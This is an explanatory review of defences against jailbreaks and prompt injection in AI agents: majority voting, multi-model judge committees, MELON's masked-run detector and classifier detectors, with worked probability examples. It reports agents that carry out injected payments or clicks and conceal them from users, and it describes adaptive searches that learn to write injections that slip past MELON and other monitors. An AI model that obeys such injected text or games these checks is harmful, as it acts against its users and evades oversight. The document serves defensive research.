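*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports, in a review of earlier work, that slips in reasoning tend to differ between samples, so a vote can remove them, while missing knowledge tends to make every sample fail in the same way.

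Agreement is a useful measure of how stable an answer is, but it is not evidence that the input was sound. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova et al., 2026) likewise defines consistency as stable behaviour across several outputs and distinguishes it from confidence, which concerns a single answer.

### Models that approve their own work

Researchers can also test whether a model's judgments agree with its own earlier output. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a stated property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question to make "none of the above" the correct answer, then answered the rewritten question.

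For medical topics, they compared this agreement with how often each model repeated mistakes that physicians had confirmed in AI answers. Models whose answers agreed more with each other made these mistakes more often, even after accounting for the models' scores on a medical exam. An increase of 0.1 in agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was associated with about 12% higher odds of a known mistake (p = 0.036).

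Agreement between a model's repeated answers predicted its mistakes across models, but not across topics within a single model (p = 0.66). A high agreement score is therefore no reason to consider a model safe, and users can't rely on it to decide which of that model's medical answers to doubt.

With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the link. Much of the link depended on one test, which checked whether a model would approve a correct answer with incomplete reasoning. A model that does so might also give medical advice that leaves out a warning, and some models may tend to answer yes. The study was observational, so it doesn't show that agreement causes mistakes.

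### Voting as a defence against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own safety rules. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested voting as one of five defences on small open models. The system generated several replies, usually three to five, classified each as safe or harmful, and followed the majority. It refused if there was a tie.

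Voting did better than a filter that looked for suspicious words in the prompt, but 13% to 15% of the attacks (about 10 or 11 of 74 prompts) still succeeded on two of the models. The best defence had a separate model examine a single reply before the user saw it, and no attack succeeded against it on one of those two models. The separate model judged what the reply said, whereas the vote also depended on how often the original model produced a harmful reply.

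Jaiswal and colleagues could not measure how much voting reduced the success rate, because they tested the defended models on different, harder prompts than the undefended ones. They took or adapted most of the prompts from public collections and earlier research, and did not optimise any against the vote. They sent the prompts straight to the model as a user's message, so the results provide little evidence about instructions hidden in a document.

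### Changing the input between runs

Repeated samples all start from the same prompt. Changing the input each time makes the runs diverge earlier, so a fault triggered by one exact input may not appear in the others. Engineers call this data diversity. John Knight, who had helped run the experiment with 27 anti-missile programs, was among those who proposed it for ordinary software in the 1980s.

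When the inputs differ, the system needs a rule for how the answers should relate, called a metamorphic relation. *Using Metamorphic Relations in Redundancy-based Fault/Intrusion Tolerance* (Di Giandomenico, Masetti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three programs that calculate sines. To find the sine of 30°, the first program receives 30°, the second 150° and the third 210°. The first two answers should be equal, and the third should be the same number with the opposite sign.

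Suppose the programs return 0.7, 0.5 and −0.5. The first answer breaks both relations, so if at most one program is wrong, it must be the first. The system can then return 0.5, using either the second answer or the third with its sign reversed. If only one relation fails, the wrong answer is the second or third, and the system can keep the first.

Some errors satisfy every relation. If all three programs returned twice the sine, the answers would be 1, 1 and −1, and the check would pass. It would also pass if a faulty instrument read 40° when the true angle was 30°, because the system would derive the other two inputs from the wrong angle.

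With a language model, a developer can reword the question, translate it or change the order of the documents, and expect the same answer. These relations are less exact than trigonometric identities, because a small change of wording can change what a question means. Some disagreement between the answers is therefore legitimate.

### Fragile attacks and plain falsehoods

Some jailbreaks contain a string of near-nonsense characters, found by an automated search for text that makes the model comply. Changing a few characters often stops the string from working. In 2023, Robey, Wong and colleagues used this weakness in a defence called SmoothLLM. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on every copy and returns a response consistent with the majority.

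Suppose an attack string works only if 20 particular characters survive, and each copy changes every character with a probability of 10%. The string then survives in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the copies, and in a majority of five copies only about 1.5% of the time. The random changes reduce the attack's success rate to far below one half, and the vote reduces it further. Without the changes, the string might work on nearly every sample, and voting would not help.

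Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM also resisted string attacks adapted to it. But an attacker can write the jailbreak in ordinary sentences, which language models can still understand after a few characters are changed. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on one open model for *JailbreakBench* (2024). It stopped most of the optimised strings but only a minority of jailbreaks in readable prose. An attacker can also search for an input that still works after the changes, as He and colleagues did against feature squeezing. By the table above, an attack that works on 60% of the copies wins a majority vote of five copies 68% of the time.

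Plain false statements survive rewording and random changes best. If a document gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, a good paraphrase or translation gives the same wrong year. Random changes might alter the year, but they would alter a correct year just as often. More drastic changes also make legitimate prompts harder to read, and changing one digit in a question about a drug's dose can change the right answer.

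Testing whether an answer depends on a false statement requires leaving that statement out of some runs. One way to do this is to have the model read each retrieved document separately. A related defence for AI agents leaves out the user's task instead.

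## Committees of different language models

Samples from one model share its training and everything in its prompt. A developer can instead send the same input to several models from different companies and compare their answers. If one model misreads a document or follows instructions hidden in it, the others may not. How much this helps depends on how often different models make the same mistake, and how often an attack on one also works on the rest.

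### The case for mixed committees

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose treating AI models like the generals in Lamport and colleagues' problem. To tolerate f bad models, they would run 3f + 1 on the same input, in isolation from each other, and act only on an answer that at least 2f + 1 support. They recommend models with different architectures, training data, hardware and suppliers.

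They report no experiments. Their scheme assumes a limit on how many models go wrong, but a hidden instruction reaches every model that reads the document, so it could mislead more of them than the scheme allows. In one of their examples, four of a self-driving car's five modules classify an object as a plastic bag, the fifth classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. They present this as the vote correcting the fifth module's mistake. If the four were wrong, the vote would have rejected the only correct module, as the computers on D-AXLA rejected the working sensor.

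The best experimental support comes from language models used as judges, which score or compare the answers of other models. Someone who wants a good score can hide instructions to the judge in an answer. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked single judges and mixed committees with a program that keeps revising its injections. An attack counted as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison:

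| Judge | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 73.8% |
| GPT-4 alone | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 42.9% |
| Committee of three models | 39.4% |
| Committee of five | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven | 19.3% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points. Maloyan compares the committees with Gemma, the weakest judge. Compared with Claude 3 Opus, the committee of three is hardly better, but the committee of seven more than halves the success rate. Maloyan also reports that committees from a single model family helped substantially less, but this claim rests on preliminary experiments for which the thesis gives no figures.

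The larger committees resisted attacks better than they would have if an attack's success on each judge were independent. At the rates Maloyan measured for five single models, an attack would then succeed on at least three of them 66% of the time. Attacks on the committee of five succeeded only 26.8% of the time, probably because a text tuned to one judge works less well on others. Between open models, 50.5% to 62.6% of successful attacks transferred. An attacker who tuned the text to the whole committee could remove some of this advantage.

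Adding models can also make a committee worse. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, had five models classify 770 harmless prompts from Singapore's public-service chatbots and 159 attacks. They scored each combination of models by F1, which balances the share of attacks caught against the share of alarms that were justified. The best single model scored 0.880, the best pair 0.896 and the best group of three 0.901. Only two of the ten groups of three scored higher than the best pair they contained, and every group of four scored lower than the best group of three it contained. Picking the best of ten groups after seeing the scores also slightly exaggerates the gain.

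### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both get wrong. Counting only such questions matters, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. They used answers from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if errors were random |
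|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline for how often models agree on a wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The cause of the agreement hardly matters for a committee, since two models that give the same wrong answer can still outvote a third that is correct.

Models from the same company agreed on about 2 percentage points more of their errors on Helm and 7 points more on HuggingFace, where a shared architecture added another 8. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13 points more of their errors than an average pair on Helm, and 5 points more on HuggingFace. Part of this rise may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, since strong models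 would tend to choose the same better answer. But if the pattern holds, the members of a committee of the best available models will share many of their remaining errors.

Shared errors also distort the scores when one language model grades others. Kim and colleagues had a model grade other models by comparing their answers with its own. It overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

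*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them. Four models beat the vote on their own, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best, as they did after marking 305 answers from each model. The average model was right on only 74.6% of the questions, so a lawyer who had to choose one without such a test would have done better with the vote. Shared errors still made the vote much less accurate. If the 15 models had had the same individual scores but independent errors, the majority would have been right on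 about 98% of the questions.

For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models' combined knowledge covers the answers. This figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because if 15 models each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. In their theory, each vote depends on a hidden score, and a fraction ρ of the score's variance is common to all the models. If each model is right with probability p, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

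Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

as the committee grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Models from different families had a ρ of about 0.6. With p = 0.8, the formula gives 14%, so an unlimited number of such models would only reduce the error rate from 20% to 14%. For repeated samples from one model, the median ρ was 1.00, and a vote of three samples gained almost nothing. (This ρ describes the hidden scores, so it is not directly comparable with the correlation between errors that determines the effective number of voters.)

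Different models are therefore clearly better than repeated samples, but still far from independent. After adjusting for capability and task type, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from the same family were more alike when judging bad cases, so buying from several companies may help less than expected. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) points out that changing the vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the underlying model, but that vendors usually train on much of the same public text. He recommends measuring how often a pair of models fails together and dividing that by the rate expected if their failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means independent failures, and a higher ratio means shared weaknesses.

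### Injections that work on several models

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack AI agents by hiding instructions in emails, files and web pages that the agents would read. For an attack to succeed, the agent usually had to take a harmful action and also conceal it in its reply to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

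The organisers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time against other vulnerable models.

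These transfer rates are high considering that many of the attacks failed when repeated even on their original models. But participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, so the collection probably contains more attacks that transfer than separate groups of attackers would have produced. One template, with minimal changes, accounted for 63 of the successful attacks, across nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

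In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the same 630 combinations of task and injection on six models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked on a planted button or link. GPT-5 clicked in 13% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 43%. On average, 82.5% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on another model, compared with 39.1% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

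Much of the asymmetry in how attacks transfer between strong and weak models arises because fewer attacks succeed on strong models, though Dziemian and colleagues suggest that those attacks exploit deeper weaknesses. In TRAP, 80 injections worked on GPT-5 and 273 on DeepSeek-R1, and the published percentages imply that 71 worked on both. Those 71 are 89% of GPT-5's total but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. Even if every injection that worked on GPT-5 had also worked on DeepSeek-R1, the 26% would have risen only to 29%.

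The number of injections that worked on both models is a better measure of dependence because it is the same in both directions. If the two models had failed independently, about 35 injections would have worked on both, half the actual number. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the expected number was about 16 and the actual number was 72. A low transfer rate from a weak model to a strong one is therefore not evidence that they fail independently.

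*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, September 2026) found that few attacks transferred between models. It took texts that had made an email assistant send a message in an earlier public challenge and replayed them on two newer open models without any added defence. The texts worked in 128 of 2,052 cases (about 6%) on gpt-oss-20b and 117 of 1,537 (about 8%) on Qwen3-30B. Even between the models in the original challenge, only 14.3% transferred.

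Several differences explain the gap between these results and the 44% to 81% in the competition. The highest competition figures come from the few attacks that had worked on the most robust model, while Russinovich replayed every attack that had succeeded in the challenge. The challenge's scoring was stricter, because the agent had to send the attacker's exact message, while in TRAP one click was enough. Nobody had adapted the old attack texts to the new models.

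Russinovich warns that replayed attacks differ from live ones. In another of his tests, an automated attacker succeeded 67% of the time against the undefended gpt-oss-20b when it could revise its injections up to six times after seeing the model's responses. The tasks were different, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the replay rates, but the low replay rates clearly don't measure how safe the model is. They are more relevant to a committee that an attacker doesn't know about, because an attacker who can try texts on several of its members will keep the ones that work across them.

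### What transfer does to a committee of three

Suppose an attack succeeds against the strongest of three models in 1% of attempts, and that when it does, it also succeeds against each of the other two 60% of the time. All three then fall together in

0.01 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36%

of attempts. If the models failed independently, at rates of 1%, 5% and 5%, the figure would be

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025%.

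The first number is 144 times the second, assuming that once the strongest model has failed, the other two fail independently of each other. The true figure could be from 0.2% to 0.6%, depending on how their failures overlap.

Requiring all three models to agree still makes the attack almost three times less likely to succeed than against the strongest model alone. But this is a modest improvement for running two more models, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 0.36% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts, 200 attempts give the attacker a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. If the three models failed independently of one another, that chance would be 0.5%. Repeated attempts did help in the competition, where the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

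### How many approvals to require

A committee that approves or blocks an agent's actions can err by letting an attack through or by blocking a harmless action. Requiring more approvals makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

The next table extends the example by assuming that the two weaker models each fall to 5% of attacks overall, and that each of the three models wrongly objects to 2% of harmless actions. In the columns marked "shared", when the strongest model falls to an attack or wrongly objects to a harmless action, each weaker model has a 60% chance of making the same error. The two weaker models otherwise fail independently.

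| Rule for allowing an action | Attacks missed, independent | Attacks missed, shared | False alarms, independent | False alarms, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model approves | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| All three approve | 0.0025% | 0.36% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| At least two approve | 0.35% | 1.04% | 0.12% | 1.7% |
| At least one approves | 10.7% | 9.6% | 0.0008% | 0.72% |

When the models share errors, a majority vote misses slightly more attacks than the strongest model alone, because the two weaker models can outvote it. The majority would do worse, missing 3.5% of attacks, if attacks that fail on the strongest model also carried over between the weaker two at a rate of 60%. Unanimity is the only rule in the table that resists attacks better than the strongest model alone. Shared errors make it less effective, but it also raises fewer false alarms, because the models' false alarms coincide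 more often.

The better rule depends on how harmful each error is relative to the other. Li and Hai define the expected loss as the share of good cases rejected plus κ times the share of bad cases accepted. The weight κ is larger when bad cases are more common or accepting one does more damage. In the example, unanimity has a lower expected loss than majority voting when κ exceeds 17 if errors are independent, or about 2.8 if they are shared. If one action in a thousand is an attack, a κ of 2.8 means missing an attack is as harmful as about 2,800 false alarms. That ratio may be reasonable for a bank transfer, but probably not for sorting email.

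Li and Hai tested such choices on real votes. They estimated each model's error rates and the correlations from half the cases, chose a threshold for each committee, and measured the loss on the other half. Majority voting had a loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold by cost while assuming independent errors lowered this to 52.50, and accounting for the correlations lowered it further to 50.77. Most of the improvement came from considering the costs. Accounting for the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but had a small effect on the loss. These were ordinary cases, some with planted mistakes, and nobody had designed them to get past a committee.

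They also show that unanimous approval can be more suspicious than majority approval. This can happen if bad cases tend to get every model's approval, while good ones often fail to get one model's approval. A well-made injection could produce this pattern.

The judges that Le and colleagues tested illustrate the trade-off with real prompts. Their published rates imply that GPT-5.1 caught 125 of the 159 attacks and raised 3 false alarms on the 770 harmless prompts, while Gemini 3 Flash caught 146 attacks but raised 37 false alarms. A system that accepts a prompt only if both models approve it would catch at least 146 attacks, with 37 to 40 false alarms. A system that accepts a prompt if either model approves it would catch only 112 to 125 attacks, with at most 3 false alarms. These ranges hold however much the two models' errors overlap. Since GPT-5.1 alone would catch at least as many attacks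 as the second system, on this test the second system could help only an operator for whom even three false alarms were too many.

### Combining scores and keeping judges apart

If the judges give scores instead of yes-or-no votes, the system also needs a safe way to combine them. *RoPoLL* (2026) treats failing judges as Byzantine faults and proves that a plain average can be wrong by any amount if even a small share of the scores is corrupt. Most real scales have limits, which reduces the damage. With seven judges and scores from 1 to 10, one corrupted judge can shift the average by at most 9/7, or about 1.3 points, which could still reverse a close comparison. The median is safer against one bad judge, just as the median of three sensor readings would have been on flight 72. Neither the average nor the median helps if an injection sways most of the panel. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026),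 a survey, describes earlier work in which short phrases developed on small models reliably raised the scores given by large ones.

Some systems let the judges read each other's opinions before deciding, which gives an attacker another way to mislead them. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) tested panels of models that answer questions about images. A model outside the panel wrote confident but false statements, and the researchers presented each one to the judges as another member's independent opinion. The judges readily accepted these statements, which did more harm than genuine mistakes by other models.

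The proposed remedy is to collect every judge's answer before any judge sees another's, and to check quoted opinions against those answers. This stops an outsider from adding a vote that no judge cast, and it keeps one judge's mistake from spreading to the others before their answers are recorded. But it doesn't protect against a forged image or document that misleads most of the judges separately.

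## Second runs and detectors against prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as programs that read email, open web pages or send money. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which names the tool and gives details such as a recipient and an amount. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. If that text contains a prompt injection, the agent may do something harmful before anyone reads its reply.

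### Genuine text that the agent should not obey

A model reads an email in the same stream of text as the user's request. Markers can show where each part begins, but the model has learned only from examples to treat the email as information rather than instructions, and it sometimes gets this wrong. It can't ignore every instruction in outside text, because a user may ask it to install a program by following the manual.

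The failed sensors on D-AXLA reported false angles, but an email with an injection may arrive exactly as its sender wrote it, so comparing ten copies would reveal nothing. Its request for a payment might even be reasonable if the user had made it. The error is that the model gives a stranger's request the authority of the user's. A cross-check therefore has to compare what the agent does under different conditions.

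### Running the agent without the user's task

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects prompt injection by running the agent twice. The normal run has the user's request and everything the tools have returned so far. The masked run has the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one that asks the model to summarise the results and carry out any instructions in them. Summarising requires no tools, so any tool call in the masked run must be caused by text in the tool results.

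The system records the masked run's calls without carrying them out. When the normal run is about to make a similar call, the system raises an alarm and stops the agent. It treats agreement between the runs as the sign of an attack, rather than disagreement as in a vote, because a hijacked agent does much the same thing whatever the user asked for.

Suppose an agent can read email and make payments. The table shows what could happen in four cases:

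| User's request | Email | Normal run | Masked run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise my email | Hidden instruction to pay a stranger $900 | Pays | Pays | Alarm before the money leaves |
| Summarise my email | The same | Only summarises | Pays | No alarm, and the user gets the summary |
| Pay the bills in my inbox | Genuine bill | Pays | Pays | False alarm |
| Pay the bills in my inbox | Forged bill | Pays | Only summarises | No alarm, and the forger gets the money |

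The second case shows why MELON doesn't stop the agent every time the masked run makes a call. Many injections fail to distract an agent that has a real task, and stopping it then would only interrupt its work. In the last case, the user has already told the agent to pay, so the forged bill needs only a false account number, not a hidden instruction.

In the normal run, a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before it pays the stranger, while in the masked run it pays at once. MELON therefore compares each call in the normal run with every call made so far in the masked run. It compares the calls by meaning, since the same action may be worded differently in the two runs. For emails, it compares the recipients but not the messages. In one test, 0.95% of attacks succeeded against this design, and 17.33% succeeded when Zhu and colleagues compared the model's whole replies instead of only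 its tool calls.

MELON was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat, with 629 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task. The injections used four fixed wordings. With GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. For the most effective wording, the rate fell from 51.03% to 0.95%. With MELON, the average success rates for two other models were 0.95% and 1.27%.

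Without any attack, MELON raised an alarm on 9 of 97 tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks, because nobody had checked the instructions. But the users did want those instructions followed, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 80% to 68%. The masked run also roughly doubles the cost of using the model, although the two runs can happen in parallel.

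### What the comparison cannot detect

Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON on three models. In 48 of them, the attacker wanted to influence what the agent told the user, for example to persuade the user to buy something expensive. MELON compares only tool calls, so it can't detect these attacks. In ten others, the normal run already had information that the attacker wanted and didn't fetch it again. The masked run did fetch it, so the calls didn't match. In the last eight, the model made up either the information it needed or a tool.

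The paper's title calls the defence "provable". The proof concerns a version with n different neutral requests, each of which produces a similarity score between 0 and 1. The system raises an alarm if the average score exceeds a threshold θ. If the expected score for an attack is μ, and μ is above θ, the probability of missing the attack is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 neutral requests, this is about 3 in 10,000. The formula assumes the scores vary independently around μ, but all the runs use the same model and read the same injected text. It also applies only to attacks for which μ is above θ. If an attacker finds a text for which μ is below θ, adding neutral requests makes the system more likely to miss it, just as taking more samples makes a vote more likely to settle on a wrong answer the model usually gives.

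### Detectors that read the text first

A simpler defence has a separate model inspect outside text and block anything that looks like an injection. Most such detectors are small language models trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. Zhu and colleagues compared one of these with GPT-4o, prompted to say whether the text contained malicious instructions. The small detector raised false alarms on 61.86% of harmless tasks, and GPT-4o raised none. Both missed at least about a fifth of the injections, though many of those would not have hijacked the agent anyway. Detectors are limited because they judge the text in isolation, and a request to delete a file may be an attack or a normal part of the user's work. Blocking every such request would make the agent useless.

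### Attacks adapted to the defence

Zhu and colleagues' attacks were fixed before the tests began. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported what happened when attackers adapted to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting uses markers to distinguish trusted text from the rest, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction that a computer has optimised to prevent harmful replies.
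- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and raises an alarm if the model fails.

The researchers attacked most of the agent defences with an automated search. One language model proposes injections, the defended agent reads them, and another model scores how close each came to success. The first model then writes improved versions of the promising attempts, and the cycle repeats up to 800 times. Against some other defences, the researchers trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

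The next table shows results for 80 cases from AgentDojo. Each range covers four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, a version of that Llama model trained to resist injections. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
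| None | 0–35% | 75–100% | 57–74% |
| Spotlighting | 0–28% | 47–99% | 39–76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0–25% | 69–100% | 54–79% |
| Protect AI | 0–31% | 81–94% | 29–42% |
| PIGuard | 0–1% | 49–71% | 31–54% |
| PromptGuard | 0–35% | 75–99% | 58–77% |
| Model Armor | 0–33% | 56–90% | 51–61% |
| MELON | 0–23% | 71–95% | 58–66% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise attack success against the two prompting defences in the table as rising from "as low as 1%" to above 95%. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, where the search attack succeeded 99% of the time. On Gemini and the ordinary Llama model, the fixed attack worked 21% to 28% of the time and the search attack 95% to 100%. Their summary does not fit GPT-5 Mini, where no fixed attack worked and the search attack succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

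The paper concludes that the prompting defences add no robustness. This is nearly true for three of the models, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 cases, chance alone would not usually produce a drop of 28 percentage points, although a single search can be lucky or unlucky.

PIGuard stopped almost every fixed attack, but the search still succeeded against it in roughly half to two thirds of cases. It was the most resistant detector, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard stopped few attacks and had little effect on ordinary tasks. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so the detectors could not have blocked them without also blocking more legitimate text.

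The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on the ordinary Llama model, without any information about the defence. It happened to find texts that triggered the harmful call only in the normal run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model a full description of MELON, it soon learned to write injections that take effect only if the agent is not summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%. On the other three models, the rate was between 71% and 89%.

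An attacker trying to deceive grid software must make several false readings agree. MELON treats agreement between its two runs as a sign of an attack, so an attacker has to make the runs differ. This is easier because the runs have different requests, and the injected text can refer to that difference. Choosing the neutral request at random would defeat an injection that depends on one particular neutral request, but an attacker could make the injection depend on what the user is likely to have asked for.

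The other defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. Attacks succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and up to 98% of the time against RPO. Many of the attacks on the specially trained models imitated instructions from the developer, exploiting the weak boundary between instructions and data. The attack on Data Sentinel always escaped detection by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it.

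### Knowledge, cost and number of tries

Defenders can object that these attackers had unrealistic advantages. Zhu and colleagues designed MELON for attackers who can't observe the agent's inputs or outputs. The automated search got feedback after every attempt, including the detector's confidence score when it was attacking a detector. Someone who emails a stranger's agent may learn nothing from a failed attempt. Nasr and colleagues also assumed a large computing budget, because they wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be.

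Keeping MELON secret helped only a little, since the search reached 76% without a description of it. The competition's participants also did not know which defences they might face, yet they produced 69 successful injections against MELON. They could, however, watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. A real attacker can get similar feedback by building a copy of the system from the same commercial model, or can develop the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target.

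The successful searches typically took between 13 and 110 attempts, depending on the model and defence. An attacker with a copy of the system could make that many attempts without alerting the victim.

The competition provides the best evidence that a defence can slow attacks. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON, so an attacker would need more than 20 times as many tries. But for GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the success rate was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it. These rates are rough because the submissions came from experts, beginners and people who submitted the same text over and over. Submissions succeeded more often against several models when PromptGuard protected them, but the detector is unlikely to have caused the difference.

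Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. How much detectors help depends on who is attacking. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at AI agents. Such tools would let people with little skill use attacks that experts have refined.

### One per cent per attempt

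If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 1% per attempt, 500 attempts give 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The table shows other values:

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | almost 100% |

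An aircraft manufacturer can estimate how many sensor failures to expect by multiplying the failure rate per hour by the number of hours flown. Attacks have no such natural multiplier, because the attacker decides how many to make. A success rate of 1% per attempt could mean one theft in ten years or several in a morning. The attacker can also spread the attempts across many people. Sending one email to each of 500 people would lead to five thefts on average, and each victim would have received only one suspicious message.

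Real attempts are rarely independent. A success rate of 1% might mean that an attack always works on one task in a hundred and never on the rest. Repeating the attack on a randomly chosen task would then have a 1% chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts the attacker made. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. A defender therefore needs to know how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts, as well as the average success rate.

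The competitions show that a low average attack success rate can be misleading. When Nasr and colleagues protected GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% or 0.3% of submissions succeeded. Yet at least one participant succeeded against each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the participants and the automated search attacked. The search succeeded against 69% of them, with up to 800 attempts at each. In Dziemian and colleagues' larger competition, participants eventually broke all 13 models.

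### Rates in 2026

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) is one of the broadest recent measurements of prompt injection. The researchers gave 19 models control of a computer's command line and set them 40 tasks, such as fixing a program or organising files. They hid instructions based on 56 prepared attacks in material the models would come across, including files, file names and error messages. Across 26,220 runs without a defence, the average attack success rate was 19.6% as judged by a language model, and 15.4% according to automatic checks for specific damage, such as a stolen file or a changed password. Compared with human reviewers, the language model tended to miss successful attacks, so the 19.6% figure may be too low.

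| Model | Attacks succeed, by the judge | By automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |

A spending limit cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs short, so its 3.2% result is not evidence of robustness. GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a necessary part of the job. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would often have noticed nothing wrong. No model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time.

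The rates also depend on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in their simple test setup and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, using the same models. Only 102, or 22%, worked again.

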